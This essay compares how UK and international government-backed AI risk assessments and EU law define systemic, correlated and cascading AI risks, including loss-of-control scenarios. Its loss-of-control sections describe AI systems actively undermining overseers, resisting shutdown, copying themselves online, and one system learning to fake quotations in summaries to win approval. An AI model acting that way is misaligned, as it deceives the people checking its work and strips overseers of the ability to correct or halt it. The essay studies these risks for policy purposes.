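# How government-backed AI risk assessments treat systemic and cascading risks

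## What the assessments are and what they mean by systemic risk

Government-backed AI risk assessments review what advanced AI can do and what harm might follow. Governments ask for them, and experts write or check them. Some of the harm involves a single AI system and its user, while some arises because whole societies come to depend on AI. For example, a hospital, a bank and a power company may rely on the same model and stop working at the same time, or the failure of one may bring down the others.

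The two main assessments grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government published a discussion paper on "frontier AI" the week before. At the summit, the attending countries agreed to support an International AI Safety Report, which has since come out in an interim version (May 2024) and two full editions (January 2025 and February 2026).

### Who stands behind the documents

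The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) was meant to give the summit's delegates a common basis for discussion. Its web page carries the disclaimer that it "does not represent government policy". Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, and the government added that the text does not represent their views either. Despite these disclaimers, the introduction states that "the UK government believes" AI risk needs more research, and the rest of the paper argues for that belief. The government also described the paper as a start that leaves out many risks, and acknowledged that some experts think some of the risks are overstated.

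Some of the material came from government intelligence assessments, according to the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The Government Office for Science drew on more than fifty experts between April and September 2023 for its annex on future risks (GO-Science, 2023).

The international series has a more complex structure. Its first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), credits 96 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Some of its members were academics, and several were officials from bodies such as the US Department of Commerce, Kenya's ministry for the digital economy and the European AI Office. A separate writing group came largely from universities and research institutes. The secretariat was split between the UK's AI Safety Institute,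 a government body, and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The Crown owns the report's copyright.

The writers nevertheless had full discretion over the content, and Bengio thanked the UK for agreeing to their complete independence. They recommended no policies. A disclaimer separates the text from the views of the supporting governments, the chair and the individual writers, though the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. "Government-backed" therefore means that states asked for the work, helped to staff the office behind it and nominated some of its reviewers, and that ministers wrote forewords, not that any state has accepted a finding. Governments are more closely tied to the work of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

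The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's role more narrowly, saying that it gave only technical feedback. More than 100 experts contributed. The list of nominating governments no longer names the United States, which had a nominee in 2025, but the list follows the word "including" and may be incomplete.

AI companies also took part in the Report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of both editions. In the first edition, Bengio put an asterisk beside every reference that was published by an AI company or had at least half its authors working for one, so that readers can see where the evidence relies on industry. The two series also share contributors. Bengio was one of the UK paper's eight reviewers before he chaired the Report, and two others, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid,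 became senior advisers to both editions. Agreement between the two series is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### General-purpose AI and loss of control

Both series cover only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI does one thing or a few similar things, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Bengio distinguished a model, the trained mathematical engine (such as GPT-4), from a system, the finished product around it (such as the ChatGPT app). The UK term "frontier AI" covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

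The two series draw the boundary of general-purpose AI differently. The UK government left out the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as too narrow. Bengio and colleagues count both DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, and include AlphaFold 3 because a model of molecular structure can serve several related tasks. Under either definition, a collapse that began in specialised trading software, for example, would fall outside the scope of both series, though the Report does use evidence about narrow systems where it is relevant.

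Bengio defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control is a future scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It may be active, where the systems undermine their overseers, or passive, where people hand over so much to the systems that they stop overseeing them. Bengio and colleagues replaced the quoted phrase with a requirement that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the new wording, people in a society that depends on AI might know how to switch a system off and still have lost control of it, because they could not accept the consequences of doing so.

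### Three meanings of systemic risk

The International AI Safety Report takes its definition of systemic risks from earlier research: "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". Such a risk can't be found by testing one model in a laboratory, because it depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for and what they could use instead. The 2025 edition covers six topics under this heading, from labour markets to copyright. The one closest to a sudden collapse is market concentration and single points of failure. A single point of failure is a part whose failure disrupts the whole system.

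This category is broad enough to include training a model on books without permission, which may wrong thousands of writers but does not cause any system to collapse. "Systemic" here means roughly "affecting society at large". Bengio and colleagues kept that sense in their narrower second edition, where systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Both editions class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside false answers and faulty code.

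In European Union law the same words have a different job, which is to pick out the AI models whose makers owe extra duties. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet several conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is almost the UK's description of frontier AI.
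- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the firms that build on a model and sell the result.

*Article 51* applies the label to particular models. A model gets the label if technical tests show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

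A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

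The EU treats loss of control as a leading systemic risk, whereas the Report classifies it as a malfunction, a category it separates from systemic risks. The Code's other three headings, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, all appear in the Report as malicious use, so none of the Code's four headings is systemic in the Report's sense. A company's statement that it "assessed its model for systemic risk" may therefore be true in the EU's sense but give no information about the risks the Report calls systemic.

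Both editions of the Report include notes warning that the EU uses "systemic risk" differently. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups for the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first Report, was a vice-chair.

European lawmakers did have wider breakdowns in mind. *Recital 110* in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and "unintended issues of control" among its examples of systemic risk. It ends with the risk of a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. But the Code gives these dangers lower priority. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, places major accidents and threats to critical sectors among the broad types of risk that providers consult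 when they compile their lists, while the four specified risks get particular attention.

Focusing on the model also makes some systemic risks hard to identify. Under the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model". This suits weapons advice, which a tester can try to elicit from a single model, but it works rather badly for dependence, because testers can't learn from a model how many of the hospitals that use it have kept a second supplier.

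Financial regulators used the term long before either. They use it to mean the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others through the links between them, until the financial system can no longer function. When a bank cannot repay its lenders, for example, those lenders run short of money and fail to pay others. This definition does not depend on an institution's capability or intentions. A small, simple institution can be systemic if enough others depend on it, and the risk can arise even when each institution is acting sensibly.

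### Correlated and cascading failure

Correlated and cascading failures are easily confused. In a correlated failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, such as the same AI model. In a cascading failure, one system fails and causes others that depend on it to fail. The example below is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any study.

Suppose ten organisations, among them a bank and a hospital, each rely on an AI service that is down on 1% of days. If each has its own service and the outages are independent, the probability that all ten are down on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^-20. The expected wait for such a day is about twenty million times the age of the universe. If all ten instead rely on one model that is down on 1% of days, they are all down together three to four days a year.

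The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day in both cases. An inspector who checked each organisation separately would find the same 1% chance of failure everywhere and could not tell the two arrangements apart. The table adds a middle case, in which five organisations rely on one model and five on another.

| | Ten independent services | Two models, five users each | One model for all |
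|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one organisation is down | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 10^-20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

When organisations share a model, fewer days have any failures, but the bad days are far worse. This matters for essential services, where simultaneous failures often do more harm than the same number spread over time. A hospital that loses its systems can send patients to another hospital, unless every hospital in the region has lost its systems on the same day. Real arrangements fall between the columns, since different models may run in the same data centre and some organisations may keep a backup.

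A payment firm might use no AI but stop whenever the bank among the ten stops. An AI outage at the bank would then cascade to the firm, and shops that rely on the firm could no longer take cards. This can happen whether or not the ten share a model. The firm is down on 1% of days in every column of the table because it depends on only one of the ten. If it needed all ten to be working, a shared model would reduce its downtime from 9.6% of days to 1%. More variety among AI suppliers makes the ten less likely to fail together, but the payment firm needs a second bank to keep running when the first one stops.

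Financial regulators would recognise the step from the bank to the payment firm as the kind of risk they study, and Bengio discusses the common outage under single points of failure. It is doubtful that the case meets the EU's definition. The model has reach, and the damage travels through the firms that use it, but a mediocre model could go down just as easily as a brilliant one, so the risk is hard to call "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The outage is also not loss of control, in either edition's wording, if engineers can restart the model the next morning. The European Commission's text of the Act has a separate category of "serious incident", which includes a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. An outage that ended overnight would not qualify on that ground, but a death at the hospital would make it a serious incident.

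## The UK discussion paper of 2023

The UK government's 2023 discussion paper groups the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It first discusses "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that can make many different risks worse. Its glossary gives the example of weak guardrails, which do no harm by themselves but may let someone use a model for a cyberattack.

The paper has no heading for systemic risk. The phrase appears once in the body of the paper, where the government compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The government noted that such industries can create systemic risks and that some have their own regulators. It then moved on to safety standards without asking what the equivalent risk would be for AI. The paper includes most of the risks that the International AI Safety Report later called systemic, but discusses them separately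 under societal harms, risk factors and loss of control.

### Societal harms and risk factors

The societal harms are a degraded information environment, labour market disruption and bias. The UK government described several effects on information that reinforce each other. Models produce realistic falsehoods cheaply, and they make mistakes that users pass on without noticing. People who meet too much unreliable material may stop paying attention to any information, true or false. Search engines that answer questions with AI may also send fewer readers to news sites, which would weaken the organisations that debunk false claims.

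This kind of problem has already spread to another system at least once. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government later attached to the paper as Annex C, mentions a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that pushed down stock markets in 2023. Because the fall was brief, the case is evidence that such a link exists but not that it is dangerous.

On jobs, the UK government mainly asked which workers would lose out and whether new work would replace the old. It listed IT, finance and law among the most exposed sectors and noted that 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940. It did not trace how heavy job losses might spread through the economy, for example through lower spending or missed loan payments. Another UK government paper, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), does warn that job displacement or the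 automation of financial markets could cause social and geopolitical instability, but it does not explain how.

The paper lists market concentration as a risk factor. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and an early leader can extend its lead by collecting data from its users and using its own AI to speed up research. The UK government linked this concentration to harms from market power: less innovation, less consumer choice, less control over personal data and weaker democratic norms. It did not include the risk of a simultaneous outage for everyone who uses the same model among these harms.

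Annex A addresses that problem more directly. The UK government reasoned that if the market consists of a few closed models that many products build on, malicious users may have fewer opportunities, but a safety failure or an undetected bias can spread to all of those products. More people can misuse open models, but more people can also find their faults. A policy that concentrates AI in a few well-guarded companies could therefore reduce misuse while increasing correlated failure.

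The UK government also identified competitive races between AI developers as a risk factor, using reasoning from environmental economics. A company that pollutes does not pay the full cost of the damage, so it has too little reason to stop. An AI developer is in a similar position when society bears most of the harm from an unsafe model. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that alone adopts strict safety measures may fall behind its rivals.

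The paper gives little attention to infrastructure's dependence on AI or to the environment. It treats energy, transport, healthcare and finance mainly as targets for attackers, and hardly considers what happens to a hospital when the AI it relies on stops working. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* warns that physical security risks will probably rise as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure. The main paper mentions climate change only as a comparison, but the UK government noted in Annex A that AI's growing energy needs could affect the environment and that the topic deserved more work.

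### Two routes to loss of control

The UK government described two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand control to AI systems, or the systems might actively seek influence. The International AI Safety Report later called these passive and active loss of control.

The handover has four steps:

1. Organisations let AI make decisions because it is cheaper than people, or at least as good.
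2. As AI becomes more capable, competition gives them stronger reasons to do so. Users also trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey that the government cited, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct.
3. Production comes to depend on AI, and restoring human control becomes expensive. It may also be risky, because AI may have changed the systems around it in ways that are hard to understand.
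4. AI increasingly steers society in directions that harm it in the long run, although no developer meant it to. Many people may notice and still find it hard to stop, as with climate change.

The evidence is strongest for the first step, while steps three and four are a forecast. The UK government pointed to recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and to medical software that has misdiagnosed patients. Organisations kept handing decisions to such systems despite these faults. But these are mostly narrow systems, which the paper otherwise leaves out, and hospitals and websites could still remove them.

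In the forecast's footnotes, the government cited research on AI and systemic risk in finance to support the claim that AI changes complex systems in obscure ways. It cited two essays, *What Failure Looks Like* and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, to support the claim that society could drift without anyone intending it. Paul Christiano, one of the paper's eight reviewers, wrote the first essay.

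According to the UK government, AI could actively take control only if it had both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person who gives a system the objective of preserving itself, or from training that leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend. Many goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a system might resist control even if control was not its aim. Researchers had seen AI pursue unintended goals in the laboratory, but experts disagreed about whether more advanced systems would do so outside it.

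The capabilities in question would let an AI manipulate people, break into computers, and survive and copy itself online. The government found early signs of some of these in 2023. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with that side considerably more often. The government judged that the systems of the time were too weak to pose a significant risk of this kind, and that the outcome would be catastrophic only if AI also held or gained control over something with large effects, such as military or financial systems.

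The handover is a systemic process that does not depend on any particular model or company, although both routes appear under loss of control. If one developer withdrew its product, customers would buy another, and a firm that kept people in charge would still face competitors that did not. Testing one model could not reveal the process. The handover therefore fits the International AI Safety Report's definition of systemic risk better than its definition of a malfunction.

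The government had some reason to group the two routes together, since both leave people unable to take control back easily. Its heading for the handover also refers to "misaligned" systems, so it assumed that something was wrong with the AI as well as with society's dependence on it. But the two routes need different remedies. An off switch that AI cannot disable would help against a system that resists its overseers. The handover requires trained staff, spare suppliers and limits on what organisations delegate, so that people can cope if they switch the AI off.

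The handover is also not a collapse, since output could rise through all four steps. The argument explains why a society might be unable to escape a later failure, but it does not explain what would cause that failure.

### How harms might combine

In the paper's conclusion, the UK government stated that the risks "can interact with and amplify each other", but it did not explain how. It came closest in the passage on loss of control, where it observed that AI would gain influence more easily if people had already handed over a good deal of control. It made no similar connection between, for example, market concentration and the failure of public services.

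Annex A classifies future risks more finely than the main paper. Its eight categories include unintended outcomes when AI systems interact with each other, and effects of AI interacting with social, political and economic systems. It lists irreversible overreliance on AI separately from loss of control, which the main paper does not do. These categories could cover cascading failures, but each gets only a line. The annex also states that complex, interconnected systems could fail in unpredictable ways, but gives no example.

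The examples are in Annex C, which contains five scenarios for 2030 that GO-Science wrote after consulting more than 70 experts. It built the scenarios from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. It left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. GO-Science meant them as plausible stories, not predictions, so they can illustrate a mechanism but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

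In one scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", international conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, and only the big laboratories can afford what remains. Open-source developers turn to systems that need less computing power. In the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, which pirate software and take over other people's computers to finish their tasks. Some users have accidents and others launch cyberattacks on infrastructure and public services. The new capabilities also lead to conflicts between blocs of countries, which make it harder for governments to cooperate in dealing with the damage.

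No AI in this story sets out to defeat humanity, and no single failure causes the rest. But much of the harm comes from people misusing the agents, so the chain is not purely accidental. "AI Disappoints" is closer to a pure accident. Persistent errors delay several high-profile AI systems, investors pull out, and a brief financial crisis follows. Many start-ups go bankrupt, and the market consolidates around big technology firms. A test for dangerous capabilities would give no warning of this crisis, because it happens when AI turns out worse than investors had expected. The aftermath also increases the concentration that the main paper lists as a risk factor.

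GO-Science also described a real cascade, in the chip supply chain rather than in AI. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan affected 75% of the world's hydrogen peroxide supply and 25% of its silicon wafer production, and several chip factories closed for months. The industry had concentrated parts of its supply chain in a few places, which left the whole chain exposed to single points of failure.

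In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", most users consider AI technically safe, but automation still causes unemployment and poverty. GO-Science concluded that controlling AI systems and their misuse would not be enough, and that policymakers would also need to manage "the systemic impacts of AI use". The main paper has no category for these impacts. The scenario centres on narrow AI, which GO-Science advised governments to include in their plans.

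The scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" also involves dependence. In it, a company releases a system that seems able to do almost any task. Once such a system is part of everyday life, it is difficult to withdraw, and people may have lost the skills they would need without it. GO-Science recommended that developers design ways to recall and contain a model well before anyone needs them. These would help with the technical side of a withdrawal but would not restore lost skills.

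### Whether AI could threaten human existence

In Annex A, the UK government found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is misaligned or inadequately controlled. It did not estimate a probability, but it reported that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it.

The discussion paper outlined three routes to harm from AI that researchers had proposed. In the first, a highly autonomous system pursues its goals in a way that harms people and avoids correction. In the second, one company gains such a lead that its model controls many key systems, or underlies the models that do. These systems then fail in unexpected ways. In the third, people become irreversibly dependent on AI they do not fully understand, and cannot contain its failures.

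Only the first of these needs AI that evades control. The UK government thus recognised accidental collapse as a possible route to catastrophe. Yet it also wrote that, to pose an existential risk, a model would have to manipulate important systems while making countermeasures ineffective. These conditions fit deliberate resistance by AI much better than the breakdown of a shared model, which does not need to manipulate anything. The annex's list of worrying capabilities, which includes autonomy, evading shutdown and self-improvement, also emphasises deliberate resistance.

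### What the Bletchley summit put first

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made misuse and loss of control the summit's two priorities. It left wider societal risks, such as misinformation, bias and mass automation, to existing international and national efforts. Whether a risk fell within the summit's focus could therefore depend on how it was labelled. If companies replaced people with AI because it was cheaper, the job losses would fall outside that focus, but the loss of human decision-making could fall within it.

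The summit's scope also depended on the type of AI. According to the discussion paper, the UK government included frontier models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excluded low-risk narrow systems and general models below the frontier. A general model below the frontier would have been out of scope even if thousands of organisations relied on it, however much damage its failure might do.

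The UK government acknowledged in the main paper that some experts thought concern about losing control of AI distracted from present harms. In Annex A it partly agreed, writing that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. It also expected work on today's problems to be good preparation for some later ones.

The summit covered misuse and wider harms in separate sessions, although its official scope gave the wider harms lower priority. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023) begins with misuse, including threats to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Other roundtables that day discussed loss of control and the integration of frontier AI into society. The UK published the summaries as chair of the summit, not as government policy.

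## The first International AI Safety Report, 2024 to January 2025

The International AI Safety Report first appeared in May 2024, in an interim version titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Seventy-five experts contributed. It already had the main structure of the full edition that followed in January 2025, and both versions sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about:

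- In malicious use, a person uses AI to do harm, for example to run a scam or a cyberattack.
- In a malfunction, AI causes harm that its user did not intend. This category covers unreliable answers, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society.

The UK discussion paper treated loss of control as one of its three main groups of risk, but the International AI Safety Report classed it as one of several malfunctions. The report also listed market concentration as a risk in its own right, whereas the UK government had treated it as a condition that makes other risks worse. The interim report still had a separate chapter on such conditions. The January 2025 report dropped that chapter and discussed competition between developers in the part on managing risk instead.

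Both versions list the same six systemic risks: labour market disruption, a global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental harm, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement. In 2023, 56% of notable general-purpose models came from the United States, and this research divide could leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Models can leak personal information from training data or from users' conversations, though researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations. Legal uncertainty about copyright has led AI companies to reveal less about their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to study the safety of their models.

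### Market concentration and single points of failure

Only one of the six systemic risks describes failure that spreads between systems. It begins with the cost of training, which has risen to a level few companies can pay. According to estimates that Bengio reproduced, training the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cost about $930, and training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $191 million.

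Once a model exists, serving another customer costs little. A hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on a model must recover $200 from each customer if it has a million of them, but only $2 from each if it has a hundred million. Large developers also benefit from their users' data, as the UK government had noted. If a smaller rival does well, a larger company may buy it, so public funding for new competitors can strengthen the companies it was meant to challenge.

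The computing behind the models is concentrated too. The report's text states that three companies control 67% of cloud computing services, but a chart caption puts the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at "over ¾". The report does not explain the difference. On either figure, if a hospital buys models from two developers, both may still run on the same cloud.

Banks, hospitals and security services then build on the same few models, so a bug or vulnerability in one model could disrupt all of them at once. This is a correlated failure, like the shared outage of the ten organisations described earlier. The Report also warns of cascading failures, but mainly in a passage on missing evidence, which says that researchers have no established method for modelling how a failure in AI would spread through society. The Report therefore gives good reasons to expect shared failures but does not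 estimate the damage they would do.

The interim report gave two examples. In one, attackers flood a widely used AI service with requests, and the public infrastructure that relies on it stops working. In the other, several banks use the same model and make similar decisions. If they all sold the same asset on the same day, its price could fall sharply even though the model had worked as designed. The bank example is close to what financial regulators mean by systemic risk, but the January 2025 report left it out of the corresponding section and used the example of a security flaw that exposes many institutions to attack. Researchers have proposed all of these scenarios, and neither version of the report describes one that has happened on a large scale.

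The remedies in this section are technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, which make each model less likely to fail. They would reduce the number of shared outages, but when a model did fail, everyone who relies on it would still be affected. Spare suppliers and manual backups would address that problem more directly.

### Jobs

There is much more evidence on jobs. The International AI Safety Report cited an estimate that current general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, where fewer people do mainly cognitive work. An affected job is not necessarily lost, because AI may help the worker with a task instead of replacing them.

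One study found that, four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted on an online labour market by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Freelance writing is an early and unusually exposed case, so the result is weak evidence about employment in general. In other studies, AI made customer service agents 14% more productive on average and helped programmers finish a sample task 55.8% faster. Among US firms that used AI, 27% reported that it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. Only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those had taken on more people.

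Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. The outcome depends largely on how fast AI improves, how fast businesses adopt it, and whether cheaper services create enough new demand for workers. The interim report called a dramatic collapse in the demand for labour a "relatively fringe" idea among economists. By January 2025, Bengio was dismissing such claims less strongly, describing them as controversial.

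Displaced workers who find new jobs earn 5% to 30% less than before, for as long as 20 years. But the International AI Safety Report, like the UK government's 2023 assessment, did not trace how the effects of heavy job losses might spread through the economy.

### The environment

To estimate AI's share of greenhouse gas emissions, Bengio multiplied two figures. Data centres and data transmission networks produce about 1% of the world's energy-related emissions, and AI uses 10% to 28% of the energy in data centres:

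- Low estimate: 1% × 10% = 0.1% of energy-related emissions
- High estimate: 1% × 28% = 0.28% of energy-related emissions

As a share of all greenhouse gas emissions, including those from farming and industrial processes, this comes to 0.06% to 0.17%.

The calculation is rough. AI's share refers to data centres alone, while the 1% also includes transmission networks, which used about as much electricity as data centres in 2022. If AI accounted for very little of the network traffic, the true figure would be about half as large. But the estimate also leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, which can be up to half of a model's total.

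AI's energy use was also growing quickly. Each year, the computation used to train leading models increased about fourfold and the energy needed per computation fell by 26%, so the energy used for training roughly tripled (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). The interim report projected that if this trend continued, the energy for a training run would rise from 40 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to 90,000 by the end of the decade, more than half of what all US data centres used in 2022.

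Such projections are very uncertain. Internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, but data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%, because equipment became more efficient. Bengio reproduced estimates for US data centres in 2030 that range from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours a year. He also cited a forecast that worldwide use would rise from 460 terawatt-hours in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2026. In October 2024 the International Energy Agency predicted that data centres would account for less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand between 2023 and 2030. The strain can still be severe locally. In Ireland, data centres used over 20% of all electricity in 2023.

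These figures measure how much AI consumes, not how harm spreads from one system to another. That spread is the main subject of *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment funded by Germany's research ministry and published by the German Informatics Society. It defines systemic environmental risks as harms that arise mainly when AI becomes part of other systems, and that spread through feedback between them. It traces each risk from the conditions that permit it, through the mechanism that amplifies it, to the damage.

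In the oil and gas industry, for example, AI helps companies find and extract fuel more cheaply. An expert they interviewed added that some data centres now want direct gas connections, so AI could become a major customer of the industry it makes more productive. An estimate of data centre emissions would include the extra fuel only if data centres burned it. Bengio mentioned oil exploration and that greater efficiency tends to increase total use, but he treated both as complications for measurement.

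Schön and colleagues also attribute correlated failures to dependence on the same few models, and cascading failures to tight connections between AI and essential infrastructure. An investigator could look for each cause separately, before anything fails. But the assessment offers no measurements of such failures. It relies on a non-systematic literature review and on six interviews that serve only as illustrations. One interview describes a waste-sorting company that gave up on building one model for every facility, partly because of the cost, which suggests that industries will not necessarily all come to depend on a single model.

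### Active and passive loss of control

The interim report described loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. It named pressure to delegate decisions as one cause but did not distinguish delegation from resistance by AI, as Bengio did in 2025.

In passive loss of control, AI makes important decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for people to check, or that people could check but stop checking because they trust the system and nobody requires them to. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate, as in the UK paper's account of the handover. Some of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough thought. That research is about individual users, so it can't show whether a whole society would give up oversight.

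Bengio devoted most of the section to active loss of control, in which AI undermines its overseers. Like the UK government, he wrote that AI would have to be both able and disposed to do this. Experts agreed at the time that existing systems were not capable enough. Bengio explained in more detail how training could produce the disposition:

- In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, people had too little time to check an AI system's summaries properly, and it learned to write convincing summaries with fake quotations.
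- In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers rewarded a system for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin had always been in the same place, so when they moved it, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

Some mathematical models support the UK government's argument that a system might resist control even if control was not its aim. But some of the main models assume that every possible way a system could generalise from its training is equally likely, and Bengio noted that this assumption is false.

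The term "malfunction" fits these cases because the AI does something its developers did not want. It fits passive loss of control less well, because every system might do exactly what its owner asked. Bengio acknowledged that this passive form had received "particularly limited study".

He also wrote that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, for example through malicious use or single points of failure. But his section on single points of failure describes only widespread disruption and does not explain why a society could not repair the damage.

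### Catastrophe without a takeover

Kasirzadeh (2024) tried to supply that missing explanation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. In what she calls the decisive view, a vastly capable AI system causes such a catastrophe abruptly. In her accumulative view, many smaller harms weaken societies until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

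Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has damaged trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and faults in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

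No AI system needs to take over in this story, but the trigger is a deliberate attack, which Bengio would class as malicious use. The hypothesis does not require an attack, since a faulty update to a shared model could provide the shock if societies were already fragile enough. It does require that damage builds up faster than people repair it and that the final collapse is permanent.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. Interconnection could make a collapse global, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. She also considered the objection that such a complex process is impossible to predict, and replied that complexity is a reason to monitor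 for warning signs. She left the simulations that might identify those signs to future work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that may involve no sudden collapse. It argues that economies and states serve people today partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they cannot ignore people entirely. If AI did this work, that protection would weaken. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes and have less reason to listen to them.

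Kulveit and colleagues argue that although people could notice a problem in one institution and use another to correct it, the first can also influence the second. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Even a helpful policy may have a drawback. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

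In the milder outcome, the economy grows and people may live well but have little say in how it is run. In the worse one, AI outcompetes them for land and energy until they cannot afford basic necessities. This account traces how falling wages would affect household spending and government revenue, which Bengio's labour section does not. The shift has been small so far. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century, and Bengio reports that labour's share fell globally by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022. The argument depends on AI pushing that share much lower.

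Making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent the harm, because the harm comes from how institutions use systems that work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. It classifies the risk as unintentional and places much of the remedy outside AI development, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs.

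The strongest published objection is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe a slide into catastrophe that nobody seriously opposes. In his view, both accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. For example, people who feel threatened by AI can organise, and their opposition can change what governments and companies do.

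This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation but expect AI to weaken both. Yet neither work shows that resistance would fail. Workers and voters have the most power while employers and states still need them, so early resistance might succeed even if later resistance would fail.

Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before such AI exists, just as a false rumour can destroy a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Such a crisis could occur without anyone misusing AI or any model malfunctioning. It would also fall outside the Report's definition of systemic risk, because it could begin before the technology was deployed.

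## The second report and the evidence since, 2026

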